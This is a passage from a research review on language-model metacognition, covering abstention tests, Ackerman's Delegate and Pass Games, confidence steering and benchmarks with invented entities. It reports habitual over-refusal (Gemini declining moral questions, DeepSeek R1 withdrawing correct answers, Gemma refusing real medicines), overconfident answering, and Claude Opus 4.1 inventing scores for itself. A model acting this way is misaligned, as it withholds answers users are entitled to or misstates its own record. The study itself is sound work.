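GPT-5.2 mini and Claude abstained on more than half the questions and chose them well, since they would have got only about one in 25 of them right. Qwen and Llama would have got a similarly small share of their declined questions right, but they answered many others wrongly.

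Gemini hardly ever abstained, so its tiny gap doesn't show that it can't tell what it knows. In other conditions, the models first rated their confidence, their ability or the effort a question would take. Across the nine tasks, Gemini's effort ratings were fairly good at separating the questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but it still answered nearly all of them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that some models fail to act on their own assessments.

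### A gap without any monitoring

A gap can come from surface cues. Suppose that 40 of the 100 questions in the worked example ask for dates, and that the model gets 8 of those right and 42 of the other 60. If it refuses every question about a date, it produces the same table, with a gap of 20 points and a Refusal Index of 0.69. These refusals depend only on the type of question, not on whether the model can recall the particular date, so anyone who had seen its past results could have made the same choices.

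Something like this happened when Bhattacharyya and colleagues combined their nine tasks. Claude's accuracy rose from 28.2% when forced to answer to 39.4% when it first rated the effort a question would take and then decided whether to answer. But on the mathematics task, it abstained on 67% of the questions and got only 3.1% of the rest right, compared with 4.1% when forced. Avoiding mathematics raised its overall accuracy, although it was bad at picking out the problems it could solve. The gap on the factual questions is better evidence because it comes from a single task, but those questions cover subjects from law to software, some of which may be harder than others.

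Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that the ratings still predicted errors after controlling for question length and an outside judgment of difficulty. They call this preliminary evidence of deeper monitoring, but it comes from ratings the models gave after answering, not from decisions to abstain. An experiment in which a model can hand a question to a teammate controls for surface cues more directly.

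Moon compared a model's choices with other models' performance, as one could compare a monkey's choices with other monkeys' mistakes. Moon trained the open model OLMo 3 7B to abstain when its estimated chance of being right was below a stated threshold. The model learned to choose better than a rule based on surface features, but no better than a rule based on which questions other models got right. Moon therefore calls what it learned a sense of which questions are difficult, not self-knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B, however, made slightly better choices when trained on its own results than when trained on another model's, which suggests that it had learned something specific to itself.

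### Habits of refusal

Training can also teach a model to refuse certain kinds of question whether or not it knows the answers. Gemini 3 Flash abstained on less than 1% of the factual questions but on 58% of the moral reasoning questions. It was no more accurate on the moral questions it chose to answer (55.6%) than when it had to answer all of them (58.1%). A habit of caution about moral topics would explain this better than the model checking what it knew.

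Current models differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with an option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the choices, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Gemini models abstained on about 6% of questions, the Claude models on 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised these rates by only five percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models. The models may not have known many of the answers, in which case they could not have noticed that the right one was missing. Even so, abstention rates depended far more on the model than on whether a correct answer was available.

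The incentives against abstaining that Kalai and colleagues describe probably explain part of this. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that these incentives affect training directly when developers both train and test a model on a benchmark such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The wording of the prompt can matter even more. Moon tested twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, stating a confidence threshold in the prompt as Kalai and colleagues had proposed. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, although a higher threshold should make models abstain more.

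With the extra line and a threshold of 0.5, OLMo 3 refused 483 of 500 questions, but it got 32% of those 483 right when it had to answer. The models had better information about their own accuracy than their abstentions suggest. Moon asked each model how likely its answer was to be right, corrected these estimates using questions with known answers, and had a program apply the 0.5 threshold. On average, the program answered 46% of the questions, with 71% accuracy, compared with 7% when the models decided.

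The Refusal Index adjusts for how often a model refuses, so general caution should not raise it. But it can't adjust for a tendency to refuse particular topics, which raises the index if the model is worse at those topics and lowers it if the model is better at them.

### When wrong answers cost points

Larger models respond somewhat to penalties. Moon reports that when Kalai and colleagues tried their rule on four frontier models, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

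The testing company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, the benchmark from which Bhattacharyya and colleagues took their factual questions. Models gain a point for a right answer, lose a point for a wrong one and score zero for declining to answer, as under Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of one half. The overall score runs from −100 to 100. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero.

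Models have since improved a great deal. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right, at 68%, but its score implies that it gets about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gets fewer right but leads because it makes fewer mistakes. It gives a wrong answer to only 11% of the questions it fails to get right. Together with its score, this implies that it gets about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong, and declines or only partly answers the rest.

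A model's willingness to answer can change quickly from one version to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, among questions the model failed to answer correctly, the share it answered wrongly rather than declining to answer fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. Most of that improvement must have come from declining more of the questions it would have got wrong, not from knowing more.

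These benchmarks never make a model answer the questions it declined, so they can't show how it would have done on them. They do limit how large the gap between chosen and forced accuracy could be. In an earlier test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and answered 67.2% of the full set correctly, which makes its chosen accuracy 72%. If it had been forced to answer the rest and had kept its existing answers, its accuracy on the full set would have been at least 67.2%, so the gap was at most five points.

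The gap for Gemini 4 Carbon could be at most about 34 points. It would be that large if the model got every question it had declined wrong when forced to answer, and close to zero if it got them right as often as the questions it had answered. To measure the actual gap, someone would have to ask the declined questions again without letting the model decline.

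## A game in which a model may hand the question to a teammate

A monkey that declines a memory test gets a pellet, but the models that Pan, Bhattacharyya and their colleagues tested received no reward for abstaining and no penalty for answering. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, gave models a reason to choose carefully. In the Delegate Game, inspired by tests that let animals opt out of difficult trials, a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate. The model's goal is to get as many right answers as possible for the team.

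### From baseline test to game

Each model first took a baseline test with no option to delegate. Ackerman used 447 questions from GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and 500 from SimpleQA, a set of short-answer questions about general facts, then converted each set to the other format to make four sets in all. The 17 models, released between February 2024 and August 2025, averaged 48% on multiple choice and 23% on short answers. Models sometimes refused to answer short-answer questions. Ackerman left those questions out, which may have removed some of the clearest cases of a model not knowing the answer.

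The model gets the same questions again, but the prompt now opens with a record of 50 others. The record shows the model's own baseline answers without marking them right or wrong. For the teammate, it shows only which questions the teammate got right. The teammate is fictional, so Ackerman could set its accuracy to whatever the experiment required. The model then sees a question that isn't in the record and either answers it or delegates it to the teammate.

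Let *p* be the model's chance of getting the question right and *q* the teammate's. Answering adds *p* right answers to the team's total on average and delegating adds *q*, so the model should answer whenever *p* is greater than *q*. Like the less-liked food in Hampton's experiment, the teammate's accuracy determines how good a memory has to be before it is worth using. The model can get *q* from the record, but it can't get *p* from anything in the prompt.

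This rule assumes that the teammate is equally good at every question. If a model predicts that its teammate would also get an obscure question wrong, it might reasonably keep the question, and it would then look worse at monitoring than it is.

If the model answers a share *a* of the questions with accuracy *C*, and the teammate answers the rest with accuracy *q*, the team's accuracy is *aC* + (1 − *a*)*q*. This beats the teammate alone by *a*(*C* − *q*). It beats the model alone by (1 − *a*)(*q* − *D*), where *D* is the accuracy the model would have had on the questions it gave away. The team therefore does better than either member alone only if *C* > *q* > *D*.

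Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions and delegates the rest. It gets 70% of its answers right, and would have got 20% of the delegated questions right. Alone, it would score 50%. With a teammate who also scores 50%, the team gets 62%. With a teammate who scores 75%, the team gets 72%, less than if the model had delegated everything. Team accuracy is a demanding test because a model can be good at telling which questions it knows and still fail by delegating too much or too little.

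### Taking out the surface cues

Ackerman's main measure is the correlation, across questions, between whether the model got the question right at baseline and whether it chose to answer it in the game. The correlation is 1 if the model chooses to answer exactly the questions it got right at baseline, and 0 if its choices are unrelated to its baseline success.

A model could get a positive correlation just by delegating questions of a kind that it usually gets wrong. A *partial* correlation removes what such a cue can predict. With correctness *x*, decision *y* and one cue *z*, the formula is

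*r*<sub>xy·z</sub> = (*r*<sub>xy</sub> − *r*<sub>xz</sub>*r*<sub>yz</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>xz</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>yz</sub>²)).

For example, if correctness and the decision correlate at 0.4, and the cue correlates with correctness at 0.5 and with the decision at 0.6, the partial correlation is 0.1/0.69, or 0.14. If correctness and the decision had correlated at 0.3, the partial correlation would be zero.

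Ackerman removed several cues at once:

- for the science questions, the field and a human rating of difficulty;
- for the factual questions, the topic and the type of answer;
- for all questions, the length and the percentage of characters that are not letters;
- for models that reveal their token probabilities, the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would get the question right.

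The last of these helps to separate "this is hard" from "I don't know this", but it may also remove some of the self-knowledge the test is meant to detect. People often judge that a question is hard by trying it and failing. If a model does something similar, its guess about other people already contains information about itself. On the other hand, the list can't include cues that nobody has thought of. Ackerman concedes that developers may have trained some models to recognize which types of question they are bad at, but doubts that this explains everything. Models from several companies succeeded, including on obscure facts that developers are unlikely to have prepared them for.

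Correctness is also a crude measure of a model's knowledge. With four options, a model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, and those guesses count as knowledge. For multiple-choice questions, Ackerman therefore also used entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over the options at baseline. Entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the options. If a model gives each of four options a probability of 0.25, the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum. If it gives one option 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the entropy is 1.36 bits. A model that monitors its uncertainty should delegate when entropy is high, whether or not its best guess is right.

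### What the models did

Many models had a significant partial correlation between correctness and answering, but no correlation exceeded 0.3 on any of the four question sets, and few models had significant correlations on all four. Ignoring the controls, a correlation of 0.3 for a model that got half the questions right at baseline and answered half of them in the game would mean that its baseline accuracy was 65% on the questions it kept and 35% on those it gave away. Newer models did better, although the trend just missed significance on the multiple-choice factual questions.

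With entropy, the best correlation was nearly 0.5. Part of the difference must arise because correctness is a weak measure of a model's uncertainty. When Ackerman compared a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, the right one had the higher probability only 50% to 75% of the time, depending on the model. A model that followed its uncertainty perfectly would therefore still have kept many questions it had got wrong.

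Only one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised the team's accuracy above that of its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions in their original multiple-choice form and by 8.6 on the short factual questions. In most other cases, the team did substantially worse than its better member would have done alone.

One reason is that many models leaned heavily towards answering or towards delegating. To measure this, Ackerman compared the questions a model had got wrong but kept with those it had got right but gave away. The four OpenAI models were each tested on four question sets, and they significantly favoured answering in 15 of the 16 comparisons. GPT-5 favoured it most strongly. Nearly all models delegated more to a better teammate, so they did take its record into account. But some were reluctant to delegate even when the teammate had got every question right, which made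 delegating every time the best policy.

Grok 3 had the opposite problem. When Ackerman let it write freely, it handed one question to a teammate who had been right 5 times out of 50, but added that its own answer would have been "Fenerbahçe Grundig". At baseline, it had given that same answer with a probability of 62%. If its real chance of being right was close to 62%, it should have answered the question itself.

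Models also relied on surface cues that misled them. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation were associated with *better* baseline accuracy. For example, several models tended to delegate questions with numeric answers, although they were better than average at answering them. Together, the surface cues often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did.

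The models' explanations don't help us work out what they were doing. The prompt didn't include Claude Opus 4.1's score on the 50 earlier questions, but the model said it was 22% when it delegated one question and 64% when it answered others.

### Playing without a teammate

Ackerman also tried a simpler Pass Game, in which the model gained a point for a right answer, lost a point for a wrong one, and could pass. These payoffs match Kalai and colleagues' rule at a threshold of one half, which makes the game closer to the monkeys' decline test.

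Results in the Pass Game were broadly similar to those in the Delegate Game, but surface difficulty had more influence. Ackerman measured how well a model's guess about college-educated people predicted its choices, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The figure was 0.07 higher in the Pass Game (*p* = 0.005). Entropy predicted choices slightly less well in the Pass Game, but the difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.057).

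Ackerman had expected the teammate to help. A model that has read much human writing may have learned which questions people tend to find difficult, and may pass on those because a person would. The teammate's record shows it that different questions can be difficult, and gives it an example of someone answering differently. The comparison doesn't prove that this is why the two games differ, but it is a reason to be cautious about ordinary abstention tests, which resemble the Pass Game. Asking models directly how confident they were was worse still. In most cases, their ratings followed surface cues more closely, and entropy less closely, than their decisions in the Delegate Game did.

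### Deciding before answering

In the main version of the game, a model responds to a multiple-choice question with one token, which either answers the question or delegates it. These tokens share a fixed total probability, so delegating can become more likely just because the answers become less likely. A model could therefore delegate the right questions even if no part of it assessed how sure it was. Hampton worried about the same kind of response competition in animals.

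Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model outputs only its decision. If it decides to answer, it then sees the question again and answers it. Among models selected for doing well in the main game, decisions still generally correlated with baseline entropy, though less strongly. The correlation may have weakened because the awkward format confused the models, as Ackerman suggests, or because competition between the tokens had produced part of the original effect. That competition can't explain the remaining correlation, so the models must have turned a weak set of candidate answers into a separate response.

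The entropy analysis depends on multiple-choice questions, so the model can see the options when it decides whether to hand over the question. This makes the game closer to the concurrent sessions of Brown and colleagues than to a prospective choice. Those sessions ruled out direct competition but still let the monkey recognise the answer. A decision-only game with short-answer questions would be closer to Hampton's design, because the model would have no answer to recognise.

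### When the answer changes between tests

The comparison between baseline and game assumes that a model is in much the same state in both. When models chose to answer a question in the game, their answer differed from their baseline answer nearly 30% of the time. Nothing in the game should have changed their answers, so Ackerman attributes the differences to "noise" in the prompt. Weaker models were less consistent.

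Such changes can hide a real ability. In the earlier example, the model answers 60 of 100 questions, and at baseline it got 42 of those 60 right and 50 of the 100 overall. If it now changes 18 of its 60 answers, ten from right to wrong, two from wrong to right and six from one wrong answer to another, it gets 34 right, or 57%. The gap between chosen and forced accuracy then falls from 20 points to 7, even though the model chose the same questions.

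A similar problem affected an earlier analysis of the game. A preliminary report on the same project, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, compared models' accuracy on the questions they answered in the game with their accuracy on the whole set at baseline. Eight of 11 models improved on the multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on the short factual ones. Changed answers can make this difference look like a failure to monitor factual knowledge. A model that is unsure and guesses again has at least a one-in-four chance of being right on a multiple-choice question but almost none on a short-answer one, so changing answers lowers accuracy more on short-answer questions. This was the main reason DeepSeek's model didn't improve on the factual questions, while GPT-4o didn't improve because it answered too often. When the report instead correlated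 each decision with baseline correctness, most models had a significant result on all four sets.

A correlation with baseline results avoids errors that a model makes only in the game. But if the model's uncertainty also shifts between the two prompts, baseline entropy only imprecisely measures its uncertainty when it made its decision. Such imprecision usually weakens a correlation, so the true link could be stronger than 0.5. It also means that a low score could come from a model that ignores its uncertainty or from one whose uncertainty changed. When Ackerman excluded the changed answers, newer models' advantage shrank but did not disappear.

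Monkey experiments require a weaker assumption because they compare average accuracy on two groups of trials. A monkey's memory only has to be about as good, on average, when it is forced to take the test as when it can decline, and no assumption is needed about any particular picture.

### Knowing that, and knowing what

To decide whether to delegate, a model needs at most a sign that an answer is available. The sign need not contain the answer, like the memory flag that Hampton thought monkeys might use. Ackerman's other experiment, the Second Chance Game, requires a model to anticipate the answer itself. Ackerman told each model, truthfully or not, that its baseline answer was wrong and asked for a different one, without showing it the original. A model that could anticipate what it would say should change its answer every time. As a control, Ackerman told the models that their response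 had been "lost in transmission" and counted how often they changed it.

Many models changed more answers when told they had been wrong, but the increase was at most about half what it should have been. Some may have been answering more randomly, or choosing options they thought implausible. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that these strategies could not explain. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini were not outstanding models in general, and the pattern of success across models differed from that in the Delegate Game, so Ackerman suspects the two games measure separate abilities.

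### A similar experiment with abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, ran the tests in the same order but without a teammate. They made GPT-4o answer 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions, then asked the same questions again with abstaining as a fifth option. In the second prompt, they falsely told the model that some questions might have no correct answer, and added that it was better to be safe than sorry.

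GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. If its answers had stayed the same, the gap formula implies that it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right, so it gave up many correct answers to raise its accuracy by 5.4 points. Its calibrated probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than its choices to abstain did, scoring 0.90 on the scale from 0.5 to 1. If those probabilities follow bell curves, answering only the 43% of questions on which it was most confident would have raised its accuracy above 90%. Unstable answers may explain part of the shortfall, since GPT-4o's first choice remained its favourite among the four answers in only 82% of cases.

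GPT-4o's confidence in the forced test still predicted when it would abstain. An increase of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Kumaran and colleagues controlled for the question's content, for how easily a search could find relevant text, and for how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with the options in different orders. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these. This is stronger evidence against the surface-cue explanation than Ackerman's correlations, though it comes from one main model and one kind of question. It does not rule out response competition, because the option to abstain always appeared alongside the answers.

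The causal evidence in the paper's title comes from changing the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, as it read the question. Pushing the activity in a "low confidence" direction made the model abstain on 66.5% of questions, and pushing it the opposite way reduced this to 7%. But Kumaran and colleagues found the direction by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with questions on which this preference was slight. The direction could therefore represent an inclination to abstain as well as low confidence, and some of the effect would then result from how they chose it. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* (2026) avoids this problem by deriving directions from uncertainty about answers to ordinary factual questions. Pushing the model along these directions also changed how often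 it delegated. Removing them had weaker and less consistent effects, so the model may have other ways to decide whether to delegate.

Training can strengthen the connection. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B on a Delegate Game, using only "answer" or "delegate" as the target. The model's stated confidence also came to match its uncertainty better, although the training included no confidence ratings. A model that had only learned which kinds of question to delegate might not have improved at this different task, though it could have if the same cues were useful in both.

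### Do newer models use the option?

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models trivia questions and a search tool, which is like a teammate that is always right. They told the models to search only if they were unsure. Because the prompt set no exact threshold, the researchers checked only whether models searched more often when their confidence was lower. The models generally did, but the relationship was moderate for most of them, and close to zero for Llama and Mistral under some ways of measuring confidence.

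*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models, including several from 2026. In one task of 72 questions, a model chose in advance to answer for full credit, take a hint and try for half credit, or decline for a quarter. A model should therefore prefer declining to answering only if its chance of success is below 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each chose to answer directly on 71 of the 72 questions. In other tasks, where they could withdraw an answer after giving it, both withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, Sonnet by 39 percentage points and GPT-5.4 by 28. Cacioli concludes that they monitor their answers but do not use this to plan ahead.

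The questions may have been too easy to show whether the models choose well. Sonnet 4.6 earned 91% of the available credit and GPT-5.4 earned 84%, so answering nearly everything was close to the best policy. They had little to gain by choosing well, like a monkey that gets 95% of forced tests right. Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored lower, asked for a hint on 14% of the questions. DeepSeek R1 declined all but one of them, and in the other tasks it withdrew nearly all its answers even though they were right, which shows that a fixed habit can override what a model knows.

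### One scale of difficulty for every model

Ackerman did not control for whether other models get a question right, which is a useful predictor of whether a given model will. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, argue that this predictor may explain all of a model's apparent ability to judge what it knows. They asked 20 models, up to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and then tested them. On the factual benchmarks, the models largely agreed about which questions were harder and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said no.

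Moran and Whiting then compared models in pairs, looking at questions where one model said it could answer and the other said it could not. If each model knew its own abilities, the more confident one should have done better on those questions. It did tend to do slightly better, but the difference disappeared once they allowed for some models being better overall. A model's confidence matched another model's performance about as well as it matched its own.

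When asked whether they could solve a math problem, reasoning models had started solving it, which made mathematics look like an exception. A model that reasons before it delegates could also start working on the question first. It would then be judging a finished answer, as Kornell's monkeys did when they bet after responding.

By Hampton's standard of private information, this is a serious objection. An observer who knew only how other models had done could predict a model's successes about as well as the model itself. The same might be true of the Delegate Game, because models probably tend to be uncertain about the same questions, and controlling for topic and length would not remove that overlap. *Can LLMs Introspect?* argues further that behaviour alone can never establish a strong claim of introspection, however carefully researchers control for cues in the input.

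However, models could agree even if each draws on its own stored knowledge. Two students who learned from the same textbook will feel sure of much the same answers, even if each searches only their own memory. Language models learn from heavily overlapping text, so their knowledge probably overlaps too. Moran and Whiting also relied on stated confidence, which Ackerman found to depend more on surface cues than decisions in the game do.

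The Delegate Game could help settle this. Researchers could add other models' baseline results to the list of controls and check whether a model's own uncertainty still predicts when it delegates. The most informative questions would be those that one model gets right and similar models get wrong, because a model relying on a general sense of difficulty would delegate them.

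## Questions about people and things that do not exist

Questions about invented things seem to avoid the Delegate Game's problem of answers that change between tests. If a researcher makes up a novel called *Starlight Reverie* and asks a model who wrote it, the model cannot have learned the answer. It appears to be in the same position as the monkeys on no-sample trials, who had nothing to remember and mostly declined the test.

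The argument for treating the two situations as equivalent goes like this:

1. The model has learned nothing about the entity.
2. Apart from that, the question is an ordinary one, like many that the model answers.
3. The model abstains.
4. So it must have detected that it lacks the knowledge.

The conclusion follows only if nothing else could have made the model abstain.

### What a model can know about an invented name

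To check that a name is absent from a model's training text, a researcher has to search that text, which most companies keep private. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, could do this because they used Pythia, a family of open models trained only on the Pile, a public collection of text. They started from real subjects, such as the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper, and used another language model to invent names with a similar background. For each of eight kinds of fact, such as where a person was born or where a company has its headquarters, they searched the Pile for a sample of 1,000 names, half real and half invented. The median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the kind of fact, and the median invented name appeared at most twice.

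So most of the invented names were new or nearly new to the models. Names of people turned up most often, as expected, because a convincing name for an Australian cyclist probably belongs to a real Australian. A model with no information about the person's birthplace should still abstain, but the name may not be entirely new to it.

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, applied a stricter rule to more than 60,000 invented technical terms and names of events, places and creative works. They kept a term or name only if it had no exact match in Dolma, a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. The lack of a match still doesn't prove that a thing doesn't exist, because Dolma stops in 2023 and a real event may go by a slightly different name. Most of the models they tested also learned from text outside Dolma.

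A completely new name usually has familiar parts. Jung and Gonen recombined pieces of real names to make invented ones such as the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". Even without having seen this name, a model can draw on information about where Melbourne is and what happens at a short film festival. Jung and Gonen count it as a hallucination if the model places the festival in Melbourne, but most people would probably give the same answer. A monkey on a no-sample trial gets no such hint about which image to touch.

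Recombined names seem harder to reject than other made-up names. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) swapped words between the real names of species and medicines to make names such as *Penapis lusitanica*. They also had language models make up businesses, events and products. All 13 models they tested, most of them from 2024, gave information about the recombined names more often than about the others. GPT-4o, for example, did so for 66% of the recombined names and 19% of the others. But the two sets cover different subjects, so the recombination may not be the only reason for the difference.

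A model may also abstain because of what it remembers, rather than because it searched for a memory and found none. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) includes the question "What is the capital of Norlandia?" A model that has learned the names of all the world's countries can work out that Norlandia isn't one of them. No model has a complete list of the bookshops in Hong Kong, so Bang and colleagues' question about an invented bookshop there is a better test of whether a model detects that it lacks knowledge.

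### Names that look invented

On a monkey's no-sample trial, the experimenter changes only what the monkey has in memory, so the choice screen looks the same as on any other trial. To test a language model with a fictitious entity, the experimenter changes the question and leaves the model's memory the same. The model therefore has the invented name in its input when it decides whether to answer, and anything odd about the name is a surface cue.

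*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* distinguishes invented names that sound made up, like "Karvistan", from ones like the "Treaty of Valmora", which a reader could reject only by knowing some history. It also includes real places whose names sound invented, such as Vanuatu. A model that judges names by their sound should refuse to name the capital of Vanuatu as well as that of Karvistan.

A name's length can also be a cue. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tests a family of Polish language models on famous names and on fabricated ones of roughly the same length. Among athletes, however, a randomly chosen fabricated name has more tokens than a randomly chosen famous one about 68% of the time (counting ties as half), or 61% with the method that the larger models use to split text into tokens. A model could therefore do somewhat better than chance just by abstaining on long names.

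People can also see differences between invented and real names. Jung and Gonen had two fluent English speakers rate how specific each name was on a five-point scale. Invented names of entities, such as "triathlon at the Shooting Championships", averaged 2.64 and rare real ones averaged 3.62, though the raters found no clear difference for technical terms. Bang and colleagues found that a language model often recognised names it had invented as fictitious, so they had two models propose names and a third combine them.

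Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, made pairs of questions that differ only in a name. They took real questions, such as who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*, and replaced the name with a fictional one of the same type, like *Starlight Reverie*. A language model replaced the names, then checked that no well-known thing had the new name and that the rest of the question was unchanged. Of 1,000 pairs, 767 passed this check and a set of automatic checks, and 128 of those made up the test.

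The main model tested, Qwen3-4B, abstained on few of the questions about real people and things, and on many but not all of the questions about fictional ones. Each question about something real was paired with one about something fictional that had the same topic and grammar and almost the same length, so none of these features can explain the difference.

The name alone can still suggest that a question is fictional. One fictional question is about the last no-hitter by a baseball team called the "Eco Tough-Guys", and a reader who knows nothing about baseball might doubt that such a team exists. The real names also come from questions people have asked online, so many of them are probably famous. The two questions in a pair therefore differ in how well known the name is, as well as in whether it refers to anything.

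### Real but obscure

A third group of names helps to separate these explanations. The study of Polish models includes lower-league athletes, small villages and minor writers that are real but almost certainly unknown to the models. A model that abstains because it lacks knowledge should abstain about as often on these names as on the fabricated ones, while a model that abstains because a name looks invented should abstain less often on these. Name length would not help much in telling the two groups apart, at least with the smaller models' way of splitting words into tokens, because obscure athletes' names averaged 3.98 tokens and fabricated ones 3.90, compared with 3.19 for famous names.

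Jung and Gonen made a similar comparison of how models behave. They called a real name or term rare if it appeared in Dolma at most 15 times, and common if it appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and set of names, abstention rates for invented names correlated at 0.755 with rates for rare ones, but only 0.322 with rates for common ones. They conclude that invented names can stand in for rare ones in studies of how a model behaves at the edge of its knowledge.

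This is expected if models abstain because they lack knowledge, but it is indirect evidence. Models that abstain more in general will do so on both rare and invented names, and that alone produces a correlation. The correlation may be weaker for common names partly because most models rarely abstain on them, which leaves little variation. A correlation also doesn't show whether the rates are equal. It could be perfect even if a model abstained 30 percentage points more often on invented names than on rare ones for every type of question.

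### A model that refuses everything

Questions about fictitious entities have no correct answer, so a model's accuracy on them is zero whether it chooses to answer or is forced to. The gap between chosen and forced accuracy is therefore zero, however well or badly the model chooses. With these questions, researchers can only compare how often the model abstains.

A model that refused every question would get a perfect score on the ones about fictitious things. Google's Gemma 2 models came close to this, refusing to describe both real medicines and the ones Bang and colleagues invented.

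Researchers therefore need matched questions about real entities. Let *n* be the model's abstention rate on fictitious entities and *r* its rate on real ones. The simplest measure is *n* − *r*, but this depends on how cautious the model is, just as the chosen-forced gap does. Psychologists often use another measure, *d*′, which makes some allowance for caution:

*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(*n*) − Φ⁻¹(*r*).

As in the Refusal Index, Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a point on the normal curve. The formula assumes that each question gives the model a signal of missing knowledge, that this signal is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of question, and that the model abstains when the signal passes a threshold. Under these assumptions, *d*′ is the distance between the average signals for fictitious and real entities, in standard deviations. The models in this table are made up.

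| How the model behaves | Abstains on fictitious | Abstains on real | Difference in points | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | undefined |
| Cautious, with a weak signal | 90% | 80% | 10 | 0.4 |
| Moderate, with a strong signal | 80% | 10% | 70 | 2.1 |
| Bold, with the same strong signal | 42% | 1% | 41 | 2.1 |

If we judge only by the questions about fictitious entities, the cautious model looks better than the two models with a strong signal. The bold model looks poor, even though it can tell fictitious entities from real ones as well as the moderate model can.

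The choice of real questions matters just as much. Bang and colleagues gave the same models two sets of real questions based on Wikipedia, but didn't match them to the fictitious ones. Questions in one set require short, precise facts from pages of all levels of difficulty, and those in the other require at least a paragraph about better-known topics. The table shows how often five of the models abstained.

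| Model | Fictitious entities | Short factual questions | Paragraph questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 83% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93% | 57% | 9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 63% | 57% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 4% | 0.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 14% | 8% | 0.1% |

Llama 3.1 8B hardly seems to distinguish fictitious entities from real ones when its abstention rate on fictitious entities is compared with its rate on the short questions. It abstains on fictitious entities 64 percentage points more often than on the paragraph questions. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the difference is 6 points when compared with the short questions and 56 when compared with the paragraph questions.

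Bang and colleagues call refusals of the short questions "false" because the answers are in Wikipedia, which they assume each model was trained on. But a model doesn't retain everything it was trained on. One of the short questions asks what rank the film *Honeyland* got in a critics' survey. Mistral 7B, which is about the same size as Llama 3.1 8B and attempted nearly all the short questions, got only 17% of the full set right. Llama may therefore have been right to refuse most of them. The paragraph questions seem to be the fairer comparison, because researchers also asked the models to describe each fictitious entity, but the paragraph questions are about much better-known things.

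The same uncertainty applies to newer models. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of a set of questions about real entities. They may have been too cautious, or they may have declined questions they would have answered wrongly. To tell which, researchers would have to make each model answer the questions it declined, as in a two-pass test. They would then have to compare the questions about fictitious entities only with the questions about real entities that the model can answer.

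Researchers can also bias the comparison by choosing the fictitious names according to how the model responds. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a set of 47 made-up names that the researchers checked by searching the web. They dropped any name that the unaltered model put in the wrong category, and four of the five names they dropped were made up. This makes sense for tracking changes in a model's beliefs, as they were doing, but in a test of abstention it would be like leaving out the no-sample trials on which a monkey took the test.

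### "Does it exist?" and "What does it mean?"

Jung and Gonen found that the wording of a question greatly affects how often models treat invented things as real. They asked directly whether each thing existed, and also asked questions that assume it exists, such as what it means or where it comes from. Six widely used open models wrongly treated an invented thing as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% when asked what it meant. The next table shows how often five models made the same kind of error on a subset of about 1,000 invented terms.

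| Model | Asked if it exists | Asked what it means | Asked about a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 3% | 8% | 3% |
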